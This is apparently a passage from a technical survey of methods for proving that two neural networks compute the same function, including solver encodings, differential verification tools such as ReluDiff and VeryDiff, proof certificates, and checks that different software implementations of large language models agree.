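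Approximate compilation lies between the two. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* describes a compiler that lists a limited number of satisfying assignments and produces circuits for lower and upper bounds. The paper also reports that *tensor trains*, which represent a function as a chain of small arrays, can be more compact than OBDDs and support the same operations in polynomial time.

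In the studies above, exact compilation over the whole input space worked for networks with 256 inputs when each neuron took at most nine values, but for no more than 36 inputs when the layers were fully connected. BDD4BNN handled a network with 784 inputs and four hidden layers of 50 neurons, but only for inputs near a given image. It took 403 seconds on average when up to five pixels could change.

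## Comparing two networks without a canonical form

A verifier comparing only two networks doesn't need a full description of either function. It can treat their shared input as an unknown and search for a counterexample, a value that makes their outputs differ. If a complete search finds none, the networks are equivalent on the chosen domain. Checking every activation pattern would always settle the question eventually, so the methods differ mainly in how they avoid checking them all.

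### Encodings for solvers

Eleftheriadis and colleagues write the question as a formula for an SMT solver. Each neuron gets a variable z for the value it receives and a variable h for its output. A linear equation ties z to the outputs of the previous layer, and the ReLU becomes

(z ≥ 0 and h = z) or (z < 0 and h = 0).

The formula contains these conditions for both networks, with the same input variables, plus bounds on the inputs. Its last part negates the equivalence. If y and y′ are the output vectors of the two networks, the choices are:

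| Notion | What the solver tries to satisfy |
|---|---|
| Functional equivalence | yᵢ ≠ yᵢ′ for some output i |
| ε-equivalence, largest difference | \|yᵢ − yᵢ′\| ≥ ε for some output i |
| ε-equivalence, sum of differences | Σᵢ \|yᵢ − yᵢ′\| ≥ ε |
| Top-1 equivalence | Class i wins in y and class k wins in y′, for some i ≠ k |

"Class i wins" is itself a list of inequalities, with yᵢ > yⱼ for every class j listed before i and yᵢ ≥ yⱼ for every class j listed after it, so the lower index wins a tie.

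A *mixed-integer program* expresses the same conditions with linear inequalities and variables that must be whole numbers. Suppose a neuron receives a value z that always lies between l < 0 and u > 0. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, proves that the following inequalities, with a equal to 0 or 1, describe the ReLU exactly:

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ u·a,  h ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

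If a = 0, the first and third inequalities force h = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth force h = z, and the first requires z ≥ 0.

A mixed-integer solver looks for the largest difference between two networks rather than any difference. To check ε-equivalence, it maximises yᵢ − yᵢ′ and yᵢ′ − yᵢ for every output i, and the networks pass if all the maxima are below ε. The largest maximum also measures how close the networks are. To check top-1 equivalence, the solver requires class i to have the highest score in the first network and maximises yₖ′ − yᵢ′ for another class k. A positive maximum means that the classifiers disagree on some input.

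Solvers usually start by letting a take fractional values, which leaves an ordinary linear program. The point (z, h) may then lie anywhere in the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), so the computed maximum is at least as large as the true one. If it is below ε, the solver can stop. Otherwise it fixes some a at 0 and then at 1 and treats the two cases separately, a method called *branch and bound*.

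The triangles cause particular trouble when the two networks are similar. With l = −1 and u = 1, a neuron that receives 0 may output any value from 0 to ½ in the linear program. Two copies of this neuron may therefore output 0 and ½ on the same input, so the program allows a difference of ½ between identical networks.

### What the SMT solver could prove

Eleftheriadis and colleagues ran the solver Z3 on a laptop, with a ten-minute limit for networks that were not identical. Their test networks classified handwritten digits, recognised three consecutive ones in a ten-bit string, or steered a car in its lane.

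| Networks compared | Question | Answer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier with two layers of 2,000 neurons, and an identical copy | All notions | Equivalent | 24–26 min |
| Digit classifier with 10 neurons, and a copy with one weight changed | ε-equivalent (sum, 5)? | Yes | 30 s |
| The same pair | Top-1 equivalent? | None | Over 10 min |
| The same classifier, and a copy with two weights changed | ε- or top-1 equivalent? | None | Over 10 min |
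| Digit classifiers with one and two layers of 200 neurons | Same function? | No | 45 s |
| Bit classifiers with 35 and 15 + 15 neurons | ε-equivalent (largest, 10)? | Yes | 531 s |
| Bit classifiers with 50 and 20 + 20 neurons | ε-equivalent (largest, 10)? | None | Over 10 min |
| Steering networks after 30 and 35 rounds of training | ε-equivalent (0.5)? | None | Over 10 min |

The largest entry, with 5.6 million weights and biases per network, is weak evidence of what the method can handle. For identical one-layer networks, checking ten times as many neurons took about ten times as long, although the number of activation patterns grows exponentially. The solver therefore can't have been going through the patterns case by case, and probably detected that both halves of the formula were the same. It failed when two of 7,960 weights were changed.

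Proving equivalence was much harder than refuting it. Z3 found an input on which two different networks disagree within a minute in every test of exact equality. Even generous tolerances didn't make the proofs easy. The steering networks output angles between about −60 and 60 degrees, and a tolerance of 0.5 radians allows them to differ by 29 degrees, but Z3 could not establish even that. For the bit classifiers with 35 and 15 + 15 neurons, it proved in 385 seconds that the differences of the two outputs add up to less than 5. It follows at once that each difference is below 10, yet proving this weaker statement separately took 531 seconds. (If the inputs are restricted to bits, running both networks on all 1,024 strings is quicker than either proof.)

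### Pushing sets of inputs through both networks

A solver receives the network as a long list of constraints and has to recover the layer structure from them. *Geometric path enumeration* instead passes a whole set of inputs through the network layer by layer. In 2021, Teuber and colleagues extended this method from one network to two in a tool called NNEquiv.

The method represents a set as all points c + Gα with α in P, where c is a centre, G is a matrix and P is a polytope. An affine layer only changes c and G. At a ReLU, the method uses linear programming to check whether the neuron's input has the same sign throughout the set. If it doesn't, the method cuts P along the hyperplane where the sign changes and continues with both parts.

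Each piece that comes out of the first network has its own smaller polytope. The program restricts the original inputs to this polytope and sends them through the second network, which may cut the piece again. On each resulting piece, both outputs are affine functions of the same α on the same polytope. Their difference is also affine, and a linear program finds its largest value. This works much like subtracting two decision structures, except that the program can discard each piece as soon as it has compared the outputs.

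For the clipping networks S and D on the interval from −1 to 2, the neurons of S cut the interval into three pieces, at 0 and 1. Every neuron of D has a fixed sign on each piece, so D adds no cuts and the program needs to compare only three pairs of outputs.

Two nearly equal networks are hard for this method to compare because their neurons cut the input space along nearly equal hyperplanes, leaving thin slivers between them. Teuber and colleagues saw a linear programming solver return very different maxima for the same sliver, depending on what it had solved before. Their program therefore checks with an exact solver, which calculates with fractions, before it treats any piece as empty.

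Cutting at every undecided ReLU took 54,390 seconds in total on nine pairs of networks. Most of this work was unnecessary, because a rough enclosure of the outputs is often enough to show that they are close. The improved program encloses the output of an undecided ReLU in a parallelogram and cuts only if it can't prove equivalence that way. This change and an approximation in the linear programs reduced the total to 1,631 seconds. The running time also depends heavily on the rule for when to stop cutting. Assuming that each path needs one cut fewer than the previous path took 1,553 seconds, while using the largest number of cuts so far took 19,191. A program given the right depth in advance would have taken 635 seconds.

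The same experiments tested MILPEquiv, the 2020 mixed-integer tool by Kleine Büning and colleagues, with a three-hour time limit. Four of the pairs are five-input networks from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The others classify digits in 8 × 8 pixel images.

| Pair | Property | NNEquiv | MILPEquiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance 1, retrained | ε = 0.05 | 167 s | Over 3 h |
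| Collision avoidance 1, smaller student network | ε = 0.05 | 85 s | Over 3 h |
| Collision avoidance 2, retrained | ε = 0.05 | 327 s | Over 3 h |
| Collision avoidance 2, smaller student network | ε = 0.05 | 109 s | 320 s |
| Digits, large | ε = 15 | 36 s | 20 s |
| Digits, small | Top-1 | 14 s | 4 s |
| Digits, medium | Top-1 | 95 s | 4 s |
| Digits, large | Top-1 | 13 s | 26 s |
| Digits, larger | Top-1 | 707 s | 386 s |

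Path enumeration did better on networks with few inputs, and the mixed-integer program mostly did better on those with many. Teuber and colleagues suspect that the 64 inputs slowed down their linear programs. NNEquiv was clearly better at refuting equivalence. With two minutes for each of 900 regions around points where two networks were known to differ, it found counterexamples in 890, while MILPEquiv found them in 305. NNEquiv has concrete inputs to compare as soon as a set reaches the end of both networks, whereas the mixed-integer solver must first find consistent values for all the on/off variables.

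### Bounding the difference at every neuron

Pruned and quantized networks usually keep most of the original's structure. Unlike the methods so far, *differential verification* takes advantage of this. It pairs each neuron of one network with the corresponding neuron of the other and tracks how far apart their values can be.

For x between 0 and 1, the networks max(0, x) and max(0, 1.1x) have outputs in [0, 1] and [0, 1.1]. Subtracting the first interval from the second gives [0 − 1, 1.1 − 0] = [−1, 1.1], because interval arithmetic doesn't account for both networks having the same x. Tracking the difference directly gives 1.1x − x = 0.1x before the ReLU, which lies in [0, 0.1]. Neither ReLU's input is negative, so the difference is the same after the ReLU, and [0, 0.1] is its exact range, 21 times narrower than [−1, 1.1].

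Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, turned this into a procedure for whole networks of the same shape. If an edge has weight w in one network and w′ in the other, and carries the values y and y′, then

w′y′ − wy = w′(y′ − y) + (w′ − w)y.

The first term is the difference carried forward from earlier layers, scaled by the weight. The second is the difference that this edge adds. The sum of these terms over the incoming edges bounds the difference between the values that two paired neurons receive.

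The ReLU step has nine cases, since each neuron may be always on, always off or undecided. If both are on, the difference passes through unchanged, and if both are off, it becomes zero. If only one is on and the other is off, the difference is that neuron's value, up to sign. The remaining five cases require some approximation, but a useful fact limits the damage: a ReLU never enlarges a difference and never reverses its sign. On the interval from −1 to 1, for example, both neurons of the small example are undecided. Their inputs differ by at most 0.1, so their outputs do too, although the separate intervals would still give [−1, 1.1]. (The published program uses the looser bound [−0.1, 1.1] here, because Paulsen and colleagues had not yet proved the tighter upper limit when they submitted the paper.)

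The ReluDiff paper compares a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons to a copy with all weights rounded to whole numbers. Bounding each network separately put the difference between their outputs in the range −25.76 to 22.93. Joining them into one difference network narrowed the range only slightly, to −21.36 to 19.13. Tracking the difference through the layers narrowed it to −0.53 to 6.81. The paper also tests several tools on two identical networks. ReluDiff proved equivalence in less than a second, while ReluVal, a tool for single networks, timed out after several hours.

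If the bounds are too wide to prove ε-equivalence, ReluDiff looks for a counterexample by running both networks on sample inputs. If it finds none, it cuts the range of one input in half and repeats the analysis on each half, where fewer neurons are undecided. To choose which input to cut, it multiplies the width of each input's range by a bound on the difference between the two networks' gradients, and picks the input with the largest product. A tool for single networks would pick the input with the greatest influence on the output, but that influence may be almost the same in both networks.

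ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 properties of networks for collision avoidance, digit recognition and human activity recognition, while no other tool in the comparison proved more than 413. Its advantage depends on small differences between the two networks' weights. Teuber and colleagues found that it quickly verified collision-avoidance networks after rounding, when the weights differed by about 0.00009 on average. After retraining, the average difference was 0.48, and ReluDiff timed out for small tolerances.

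### Differences that remember the input

An interval bounds a difference but does not record how the difference depends on the input, so the analysis of later layers can't use that dependence. Paulsen and colleagues already kept some of it by bounding the difference above and below by linear functions of the input where possible, and their second tool, NeuroDiff, also from 2020, made these approximations finer. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber and colleagues introduced VeryDiff, which represents the differences by *zonotopes* instead.

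A zonotope describes each value as a constant plus a weighted sum of symbols e₁, e₂, …, each of which ranges from −1 to 1. Values that contain the same symbol vary together. Affine layers only change the constant and the weights. For an undecided ReLU whose input z ranges from l to u, the program replaces the output by

λz + μ + μe,  with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −λl/2,

where e is a new symbol that stands for the error.

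VeryDiff carries three zonotopes through the layers, one for each network and one for their difference. Take the two neurons again on the interval from −1 to 1, so that x = e₁. The separate zonotopes are

max(0, x): 0.5e₁ + 0.25 + 0.25e₂,

max(0, 1.1x): 0.55e₁ + 0.275 + 0.275e₃.

Subtracting the two networks' zonotopes gives 0.05e₁ + 0.025 − 0.25e₂ + 0.275e₃, which ranges from −0.55 to 0.6. The errors that e₂ and e₃ stand for are nearly equal, but their terms can't cancel because the symbols are separate. The difference zonotope is 0.1e₁ before the ReLU and 0.05e₁ + 0.05e₄ after it, which ranges from −0.1 to 0.1. The true difference ranges from 0 to 0.1.

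VeryDiff adds a new error symbol for the difference in only three of the nine ReLU cases, when both neurons are undecided or when either one is undecided and the other is always on. For pruned networks with missing neurons, zero rows can pad the thinner layer so that every neuron has a partner. When a proof fails, VeryDiff halves the input region along a single input and tries again. Because it splits the region only in this way, it isn't guaranteed to reach an answer.

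Teuber and colleagues tested ε-equivalence on pruned networks, allowing two minutes per query. Some comparisons included two general verifiers, α,β-CROWN and Marabou, which received both networks joined into one. α,β-CROWN was the fastest verifier at the 2024 verification competition, and Marabou was the fastest that runs only on ordinary processors.

| Tool | Collision avoidance, 306 queries: proved | Refuted | Digits, 701 queries: proved | Refuted |
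|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | 352 | 62 |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 175 | 110 |
| Marabou | 110 | 109 | 10 | 24 |
| NNEquiv | 37 | 142 | 0 | 103 |
| MILPEquiv | 16 | 3 | Not run in full | Not run in full |

The digit classifiers had 784 inputs and two layers of 100 neurons, and pruning had removed 5 percent of the neurons. Without the difference zonotope, VeryDiff proved only 23 of these queries instead of 352. For the collision-avoidance networks, the difference zonotope hardly mattered, with 150 proofs against 149. NeuroDiff checks a slightly different property, that one chosen output changes by at most ε, so it needed a separate comparison. VeryDiff proved 169 queries of this kind for the collision-avoidance networks and 457 for the digit classifiers, while NeuroDiff proved 121 and 410.

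### Why top-1 equivalence gains less

ε-equivalence doesn't imply top-1 equivalence, and in the experiments of Teuber and colleagues, tight bounds on the difference didn't help to prove top-1 equivalence either. With the difference zonotope, VeryDiff proved slightly fewer top-1 queries on digits, 885 instead of 895 in one set and 1,401 instead of 1,433 in another, because the extra computation took time.

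Near a decision boundary, a bound on the difference between two networks' outputs can't by itself prove top-1 equivalence. Let m be the first network's lead for class A over class B, and suppose the verifier has proved that the second network's lead differs from m by at most d. The second lead is then at least m − d. Top-1 equivalence requires the second lead to be non-negative whenever m is, but when m is 0, the bound only guarantees a second lead of at least −d. However small d is, the second network could still choose a different class. Representing the difference another way wouldn't help.

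If the first network must have a lead of at least t, the same bound becomes useful, because any d ≤ t is enough. Teuber and colleagues obtain such a lead from the network's own confidence. Their *δ-top-1 equivalence* requires the second network to choose the same class as the first wherever softmax gives the first network's choice a probability of at least δ. All other classes together then have at most 1 − δ, so the winning score zᵢ exceeds every other score zⱼ by at least

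ln(δ/(1 − δ)).

For δ = 0.9, this is about 2.2. The condition is linear, so VeryDiff can add it to a linear program without handling softmax directly.

The linear condition is exact for two classes, but with more classes it also admits some inputs with lower confidence, down to 0.69 for five classes and δ = 0.9. Proofs remain valid because they cover more inputs than necessary, but a counterexample may have confidence below δ and so not violate the original property. The property also relies on the first network's confidence being meaningful, since any second network passes if the first is never 90 percent confident.

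### Particle jets

The main test of this property came from particle physics. Detectors at CERN's Large Hadron Collider produce far more data than computers can store, and a small network could help decide in real time which events to keep. Teuber and colleagues trained four networks to sort jets of particles into five classes, using 16 measured features. Three had two layers of 20, 40 or 80 neurons, and one had four layers of 20. They then removed 10 to 50 percent of the neurons and trained each network a little further, giving 40 pairs to compare. The input regions were boxes that extended from 0.1 to 3 standard deviations in each feature, much larger than the usual neighbourhoods of single data points.

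Of the 1,600 queries, 1,427 had counterexamples. Pruning had reduced the accuracy of some of the networks from about 75 percent to less than 50. Of the remaining 173 queries, VeryDiff proved 77 within ten minutes each, and α,β-CROWN proved 18. VeryDiff was faster by a median factor of 324.5 on the queries that both tools proved.

This factor comes from at most 18 queries, and Teuber and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on a single processor thread with settings they adapted from the collision-avoidance benchmark. The difference zonotope explains only part of the gap, since VeryDiff proved 73 queries without it. The difference zonotope helped most at moderate thresholds. For one network with two layers of 20 neurons, the full tool proved 0.9-top-1 equivalence after 10 percent pruning in 300 seconds. Without the difference zonotope, it had covered 19 percent of the input region when it ran out of time.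 At a threshold of 1 − 10⁻⁷, VeryDiff was sometimes better without the difference zonotope, but so few inputs reach this confidence that the guarantee is of little use.

On a second set of networks, which classify grains of rice, the difference zonotope often made proofs more than 100 times faster when the entries of the weight matrices differed by less than 20 in total. The benefit declined as the differences grew, and was smaller for networks with four layers than for those with two. Teuber and colleagues suggest making networks wider instead of deeper if someone will have to check their equivalence later.

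### From two networks to two inputs

Two papers from 2026 apply these ideas to *global robustness*, which compares one network with itself on two nearby inputs. Whenever two inputs in a region differ by at most some amount, the outputs must differ by at most another. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* uses VeryDiff's representation to check this. Its introductory example first compares two copies of a network on the same input, and the difference zonotope gives the interval [0, 0] for the difference between their outputs.

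Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, present SABRE, a tool that splits cases by the sign of Δ, the difference between the values that two paired neurons receive, rather than by whether a single neuron is on or off, as ordinary branch and bound does. The difference after the ReLU, Δ′, always lies between 0 and Δ. If Δ may have either sign, a linear enclosure of the possible points (Δ, Δ′) is a parallelogram that also contains many impossible ones. Once the sign of Δ is known, the possible points form a triangle, which linear inequalities describe exactly.

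SABRE chooses the pair whose split should tighten the final bound most. On 817 problems with collision-avoidance, digit, object and traffic-sign networks, it solved more problems in less time than tools that split single neurons. The sign of Δ alone doesn't determine the difference after the ReLU, so the method can't settle every case. To compare two different networks, SABRE would also need the term (w′ − w)y from ReluDiff, which is zero when both copies have the same weights.

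### Choosing the precision of a quantized network

Most uses of an equivalence checker end with a yes or no, but *CEG4N* (Matos, Bessa and colleagues, 2022) uses the "no" answers to improve the compressed network. The goal is to store each layer's weights in as few bits as possible without changing the network's decisions. Storing a layer's weights in n bits rounds them to multiples of 2M/(2ⁿ − 1), where M is the largest absolute value among them, so each additional bit roughly halves the rounding error.

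The procedure alternates between two programs. A genetic algorithm, which varies and recombines candidate solutions, proposes a number of bits for each layer. It minimises the total number of bits and only has to preserve the original network's decisions on a short list of inputs. A software verifier then checks the proposal on whole neighbourhoods of given data points. If it finds an input to which the quantized network assigns a different class, that input joins the list and the search starts again. If it finds no such input, the procedure returns the proposal. If even the largest allowed number of bits fails, the procedure reports failure.

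Matos and colleagues tried this on collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs and on much smaller classifiers of digits, wheat seeds and iris flowers, allowing between 2 and 52 bits per layer. They report up to 72 percent better accuracy than an existing quantization technique. The guarantee is narrower than full equivalence because it covers only inputs inside the neighbourhoods. They assume that the original network assigns a single class throughout each neighbourhood, and check that the quantized network assigns the same class.

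### Proofs that another program can check

Running both networks on a counterexample is enough to confirm it, but accepting the answer "equivalent" normally means trusting the verifier, which can be wrong. In the VeryDiff experiments, Marabou returned false counterexamples for 13 queries on which all other tools had proved equivalence. A bug that made a verifier wrongly report equivalence would be harder to notice. Teuber and colleagues also write that none of the available equivalence checkers comes with a sound argument about rounding errors.

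Gokavarapu describes certificates that a separate program can check in exact arithmetic. They were designed for safety properties of a single network, but ε-equivalence becomes such a property once both networks are joined into a difference network. To prove that a system of linear inequalities has no solution, a certificate lists non-negative numbers by which to multiply the inequalities so that they add up to an obvious contradiction, such as 0 ≤ −1. *Farkas' lemma* guarantees that such numbers exist whenever the system has no solution.

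Suppose a verifier claims that max(0, x) and max(0, 1.1x) differ by less than 0.2 on [0, 1]. Both neurons are on there, so a counterexample with the second output larger would have to satisfy

−0.1x ≤ −0.2,  x ≤ 1.

Multiplying the first inequality by 1 and the second by 0.1, then adding them, gives 0 ≤ −0.1. For a counterexample with the first output larger, the inequalities are 0.1x ≤ −0.2 and −x ≤ 0, and the same multipliers give 0 ≤ −0.2. However the verifier found the multipliers, the checker only has to confirm that they are non-negative, that x cancels and that the right-hand side is negative.

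For larger networks, the verifier splits undecided ReLUs into cases and supplies multipliers for each case. A similar certificate proves the bounds l and u that the mixed-integer encoding needs, except that the sum is the desired inequality instead of a contradiction. Gokavarapu shows that a contradiction in d variables needs at most d + 1 nonzero multipliers, so the certificate for each case stays short. The number of cases can still grow exponentially, and as with derivations in Łukasiewicz logic, short certificates for all equivalent pairs would imply NP = coNP. These certificates also don't cover rounding in the deployed networks.

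### One answer for each pair

A collection of 1,000 models contains 499,500 pairs. At two minutes per pair, the time limit for VeryDiff's ε-equivalence queries, one computer would need almost two years to check them all. With a canonical form, it would compute 1,000 forms, sort them and look for identical adjacent entries. To check whether a new model is already in the collection, it would compute one more form and look it up, whereas a pairwise checker has to compare the new model with one member of every known equivalence class.

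In practice, running all models on the same few hundred inputs and grouping them by their outputs avoids most of this work. This separates nearly all models that compute different functions, so only models with identical outputs need a proof. For functional equivalence, not every pair within a group needs its own proof, because two models that are both equivalent to a third are equivalent to each other.

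Neither shortcut applies directly to ε-equivalence, the property that differential verification handles best. Two models within ε of each other may still fall on different sides of any threshold used to sort them, and ε-equivalence is not transitive. An engineer with ten compressed versions of one network can check each against the original with ten proofs. Guaranteeing that any two versions are within ε of each other takes 45 proofs, one for each pair, unless the first ten use a tolerance of ε/2.

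## Checking that two implementations of a large model agree

The checkers in the previous section mostly compare networks whose weights differ. A company that runs a large language model also has to compare different programs that should use the same weights. An engineer may change the program by fusing several operations into one for speed, spreading the computation over many processors, moving the model to another software library, or translating it into a circuit.

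Mistakes in such changes often produce no error message. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training program that loaded OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b with some of its weight matrices transposed (rows and columns exchanged). The matrices are square, so no size check failed. The training loss, a measure of error, started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, but it still fell during training.

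Splitting a computation causes similar mistakes. Two processors can share the matrix product XA by dividing X into an upper half X₁ and a lower half X₂, as long as each processor has all of A. *It Takes Two to Entangle* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports a bug at ByteDance in which the software also divided A, into A₁ and A₂. The processors computed X₁A₁ and X₂A₂ but not X₁A₂ or X₂A₁, yet all the intermediate results had the expected sizes.

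### Sorting operations into classes of equals

A *computation graph* describes what such a program does. Its nodes are operations on *tensors* (arrays of numbers, such as vectors and matrices), and its edges carry the result of one operation to the next. Several recent tools compare two graphs by rewriting, much as one can use the axioms of Łukasiewicz logic to rewrite one formula into another.

These tools put both graphs into an *e-graph*, a data structure that groups equal expressions into classes. Applying a rewrite rule such as x + y = y + x merges classes or adds an expression to one. It never removes anything, so applying one rule first does not prevent another from being applied later. Merges also spread by *congruence*, meaning that if a and b are in the same class, then f(a) and f(b) are equal too, for any operation f. *HEC* (2025), which applies the method to transformations of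 ordinary code, counts two programs as equivalent when their nodes are in the same class.

Zhan, Xia and Hu (2026), in *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models*, use an e-graph to compare two widely used libraries. Hugging Face's Transformers provides reference implementations of many models, and vLLM provides faster ones for serving users. The libraries build the same model from different operations, and writing a rule by hand for every difference would be impractical. Their tool, Emerge, therefore runs both programs on the same input and uses the resulting numbers to find rules. For the language model GPT-2, it works like this:

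1. Emerge matches the inputs and weights. One library stores a certain weight matrix transposed, which Emerge discovers by comparing the loaded numbers. It also tries reshaping, splitting and joining tensors.
2. Both programs begin with the same operations, so congruence merges these nodes without any rule.
3. Emerge looks for nodes in different classes whose outputs agree to within a tolerance of 0.01. One such pair is addmm(b, a, c), which computes ac + b, and linear(a, w, b), which multiplies a by the transpose of w and adds b.
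4. It traces both nodes back to classes on which both depend and replaces these with variables. This gives the rule linear(a, transpose(c), b) = addmm(b, a, c). Emerge chooses the most general version, so a can be any tensor of a suitable shape.
5. It validates the rule. An SMT solver can prove rules that involve only simple arithmetic or rearrange the entries of a tensor. Emerge tests other rules on random inputs.
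6. It merges the two nodes, updates the rest of the e-graph, and continues until the two outputs are in the same class or it reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

The attention step, in which the model combines information from different positions in the text, differs most between the libraries. Transformers uses several operations, while vLLM uses a single fused one whose internal steps do not appear in the graph. Emerge can only test the rule that connects the two versions, but it can then reuse it in every later layer.

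### What Emerge found

Emerge merged the outputs for models from all five families that Zhan and colleagues tried: GPT-2, Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi. Times ranged from 11 seconds for a GPT-2 model with 70 million parameters to 350 seconds for a Mistral model with 12 billion. Each model needed 14 to 21 rules. Of the 86 rules in total, the solver proved 64, and the other 22 only passed random tests. Those 22 include rules for attention, so the result for a whole model depends partly on testing.

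The tolerance is another weakness. An e-graph treats all members of a class as exactly equal, but a test can show only that two results are close, and closeness is not transitive. Emerge also merges weight tensors directly if their values match within the tolerance. Many weights in language models are not much larger than 0.01, so as Zhan and colleagues describe it, the procedure might accept a copy with noticeably different weights. Comparing the stored weights exactly, after any rearrangement, would prevent this.

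Zhan and colleagues also tested Emerge on 13 known bugs. It detected ten, while TTrace, a tool that compares intermediate results numerically, detected seven. Emerge identified the exact faulty operation for six of the ten. Of the three bugs it missed, two were in program branches that the test inputs never triggered, and one involved loading weights, which happens outside the graph.

One of the detected bugs came from the choice between two formulas for GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. The two formulas never differ by more than about 0.0005, so comparing outputs at that node with a tolerance of 0.01 would not have revealed the bug. Emerge probably detected it because it also checks that the settings of the operations in a rule are consistent.

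Emerge found eight new problems in current versions of the libraries, and the developers confirmed all eight. Three involved some fast attention routines ignoring the setting that controls how attention scores are scaled. Another was that vLLM had left out Qwen1's correction for long texts.

### Why large models are within reach

A ReLU layer with 10,000 neurons has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ activation patterns, but in a computation graph it is a single node. If two such nodes receive equal inputs, their outputs are equal by congruence, and the checker does not need to determine which neurons are on. The same argument works for softmax and other operations that have no linear regions. This works because the two graphs are largely alike, so the checker only has to prove equivalence where they differ.

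*Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents Scalify, a tool that compares a program for one device with a version spread over many. In tests, its running time grew linearly with the number of layers and did not depend on the size of the tensors. Scalify checks one layer at a time and reuses its results for layers with the same structure. It checked Llama-3.1 with 405 billion parameters this way in 2 minutes 37 seconds, on a computer with a six-core processor and 16 GB of memory, but ran out of resources on a model with 8 billion parameters when it did not divide the work by layer. It also detected 17 of 19 known bugs and found five new ones in Amazon's software.

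*TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) uses an SMT solver to check a complete training step, including gradient computation. It divides the graphs into stages and shrinks the tensors in each stage. Shrinking works because an operation such as matrix multiplication applies the same formula to every entry of its result. Lu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, equality for small tensors implies equality for large ones. One condition is that a sum must keep at least two terms, since otherwise the addition would disappear from the problem.

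| Tool | Programs compared | Method | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerge | Two libraries | Rules inferred from runs | 11–350 s, up to 12 billion parameters |
| Scalify | One device and 32 processor cores, without training | Hand-written rules | 48 s to 3 min, up to 405 billion |
| Entangle | One device and several | Hand-written rules | 10–245 s, for models including GPT and Llama-3 |
| TrainVerify | One device and up to 8,192, with training | SMT solver | 0.2–9 h, up to 671 billion |

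Zulkifli and colleagues write that TrainVerify takes days for the Llama model with 405 billion parameters, but Lu and colleagues report eight hours. Scalify still takes far less time for a model of the same size, but it checks a much smaller task, running the trained model on 32 cores instead of training it on 8,192 processors.

Programs that search for faster implementations need the same kind of check. *Prism* (2026), for example, uses algebraic axioms to confirm that an optimised program is equivalent to the original.

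### Equalities that no rule expresses

A valid rewrite rule holds for all values of its variables, and in these systems the weights are variables. A proof by rewriting therefore usually shows that two programs agree for every choice of weights. But many equalities between networks hold only for particular weights. For example, the clipping networks D and S compute the same function, but the same graphs with other weights would compute different functions. A rule that turned one graph into the other would be invalid, and random tests would quickly reject it.

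For the same reason, rewriting cannot show that a network computes the same function after a neuron that is never on is deleted. Emerge would probably fail even to match a network with a copy whose hidden neurons are in a different order. It relates weight tensors only by transposing, reshaping, splitting and joining them, and an arbitrary reordering could require splitting a tensor into one piece per neuron.

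Two outputs that stay in different classes may thus still be equal. For Łukasiewicz logic, Chang's theorem guarantees that the axioms connect any two equivalent formulas, but the rule sets of these tools have no such guarantee. Zulkifli and colleagues state that Scalify cannot verify every correct program. Wang and colleagues say the same of their tool, Entangle, which may falsely report a bug if only one of the programs uses a fused operation or if the two perform their operations in different orders. They encountered no false alarms in their tests.

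### From a PyTorch program to a circuit

A circuit for a neural network has little structure in common with the program it implements, because a single multiplication becomes hundreds of logic gates. *EquivFusion* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses solvers instead of rewriting the two into a common form, as some checkers for quantized networks do. The tool translates both descriptions into a common language and joins them into one circuit that signals whether their outputs differ. A solver then searches for an input that makes them differ.

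In one example, Zhu and colleagues check a dot product of two vectors, each with two 8-bit whole numbers. The specification is a short program in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, and the implementation is a list of logic gates. With an 8-bit output, the solver proved the two equivalent. With a 32-bit output, it found a mismatch, which they trace to *sign extension* in the circuit, an operation that widens a number by repeating its first bit so that a negative number keeps its value.

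This example, which is not from the paper, shows how an 8-bit output can hide such a difference. The dot product of (100, 0) and (2, 0) is 200, but signed 8-bit numbers only go up to 127. 8-bit arithmetic produces 11001000, which represents 200 − 256 = −56. Widening this result to 32 bits gives −56, while widening the inputs before multiplying gives 200. Both results have the same last eight bits.

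The example is small enough to check without a solver, since four 8-bit inputs have only about 4.3 billion combinations. In a harder example, EquivFusion proved that a C++ program and a circuit produce the same results when sorting eight numbers, although one uses bubble sort and the other uses bitonic sort. If each number has eight bits, there are about 1.8·10¹⁹ possible inputs.

### Equal over the real numbers, different on a computer

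Whole-number arithmetic with a fixed number of bits gives the same sum in any order, even when it overflows. Floating-point arithmetic does not. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, the representable numbers between 256 and 512 are 2 apart. The number 257 lies halfway between two of them, and the usual rounding rule sends it to 256. Therefore

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256,

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258.

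In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 16,777,216 twice gives 16,777,216 because each result is rounded, but adding the two 1s first gives 16,777,218. Spreading a sum over several processors changes the order of addition, so even a correct parallel program may return slightly different numbers. If a language model's two highest scores are nearly tied, such a difference can change the next word and the text that follows.

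Rewriting tools generally treat (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) as equal. *Unleashing the Power of Equality Saturation for Tensor Program Superoptimization* (2026) states that its algebraic rules assume real arithmetic, and Lu and colleagues exclude rounding and the order of summation from their proofs. These simplifications prevent false alarms about harmless differences, but they also hide errors caused by rounding. Scalify can detect that two programs use different number formats, because the formats appear in the graph, but it does not calculate how much rounding changes the result.

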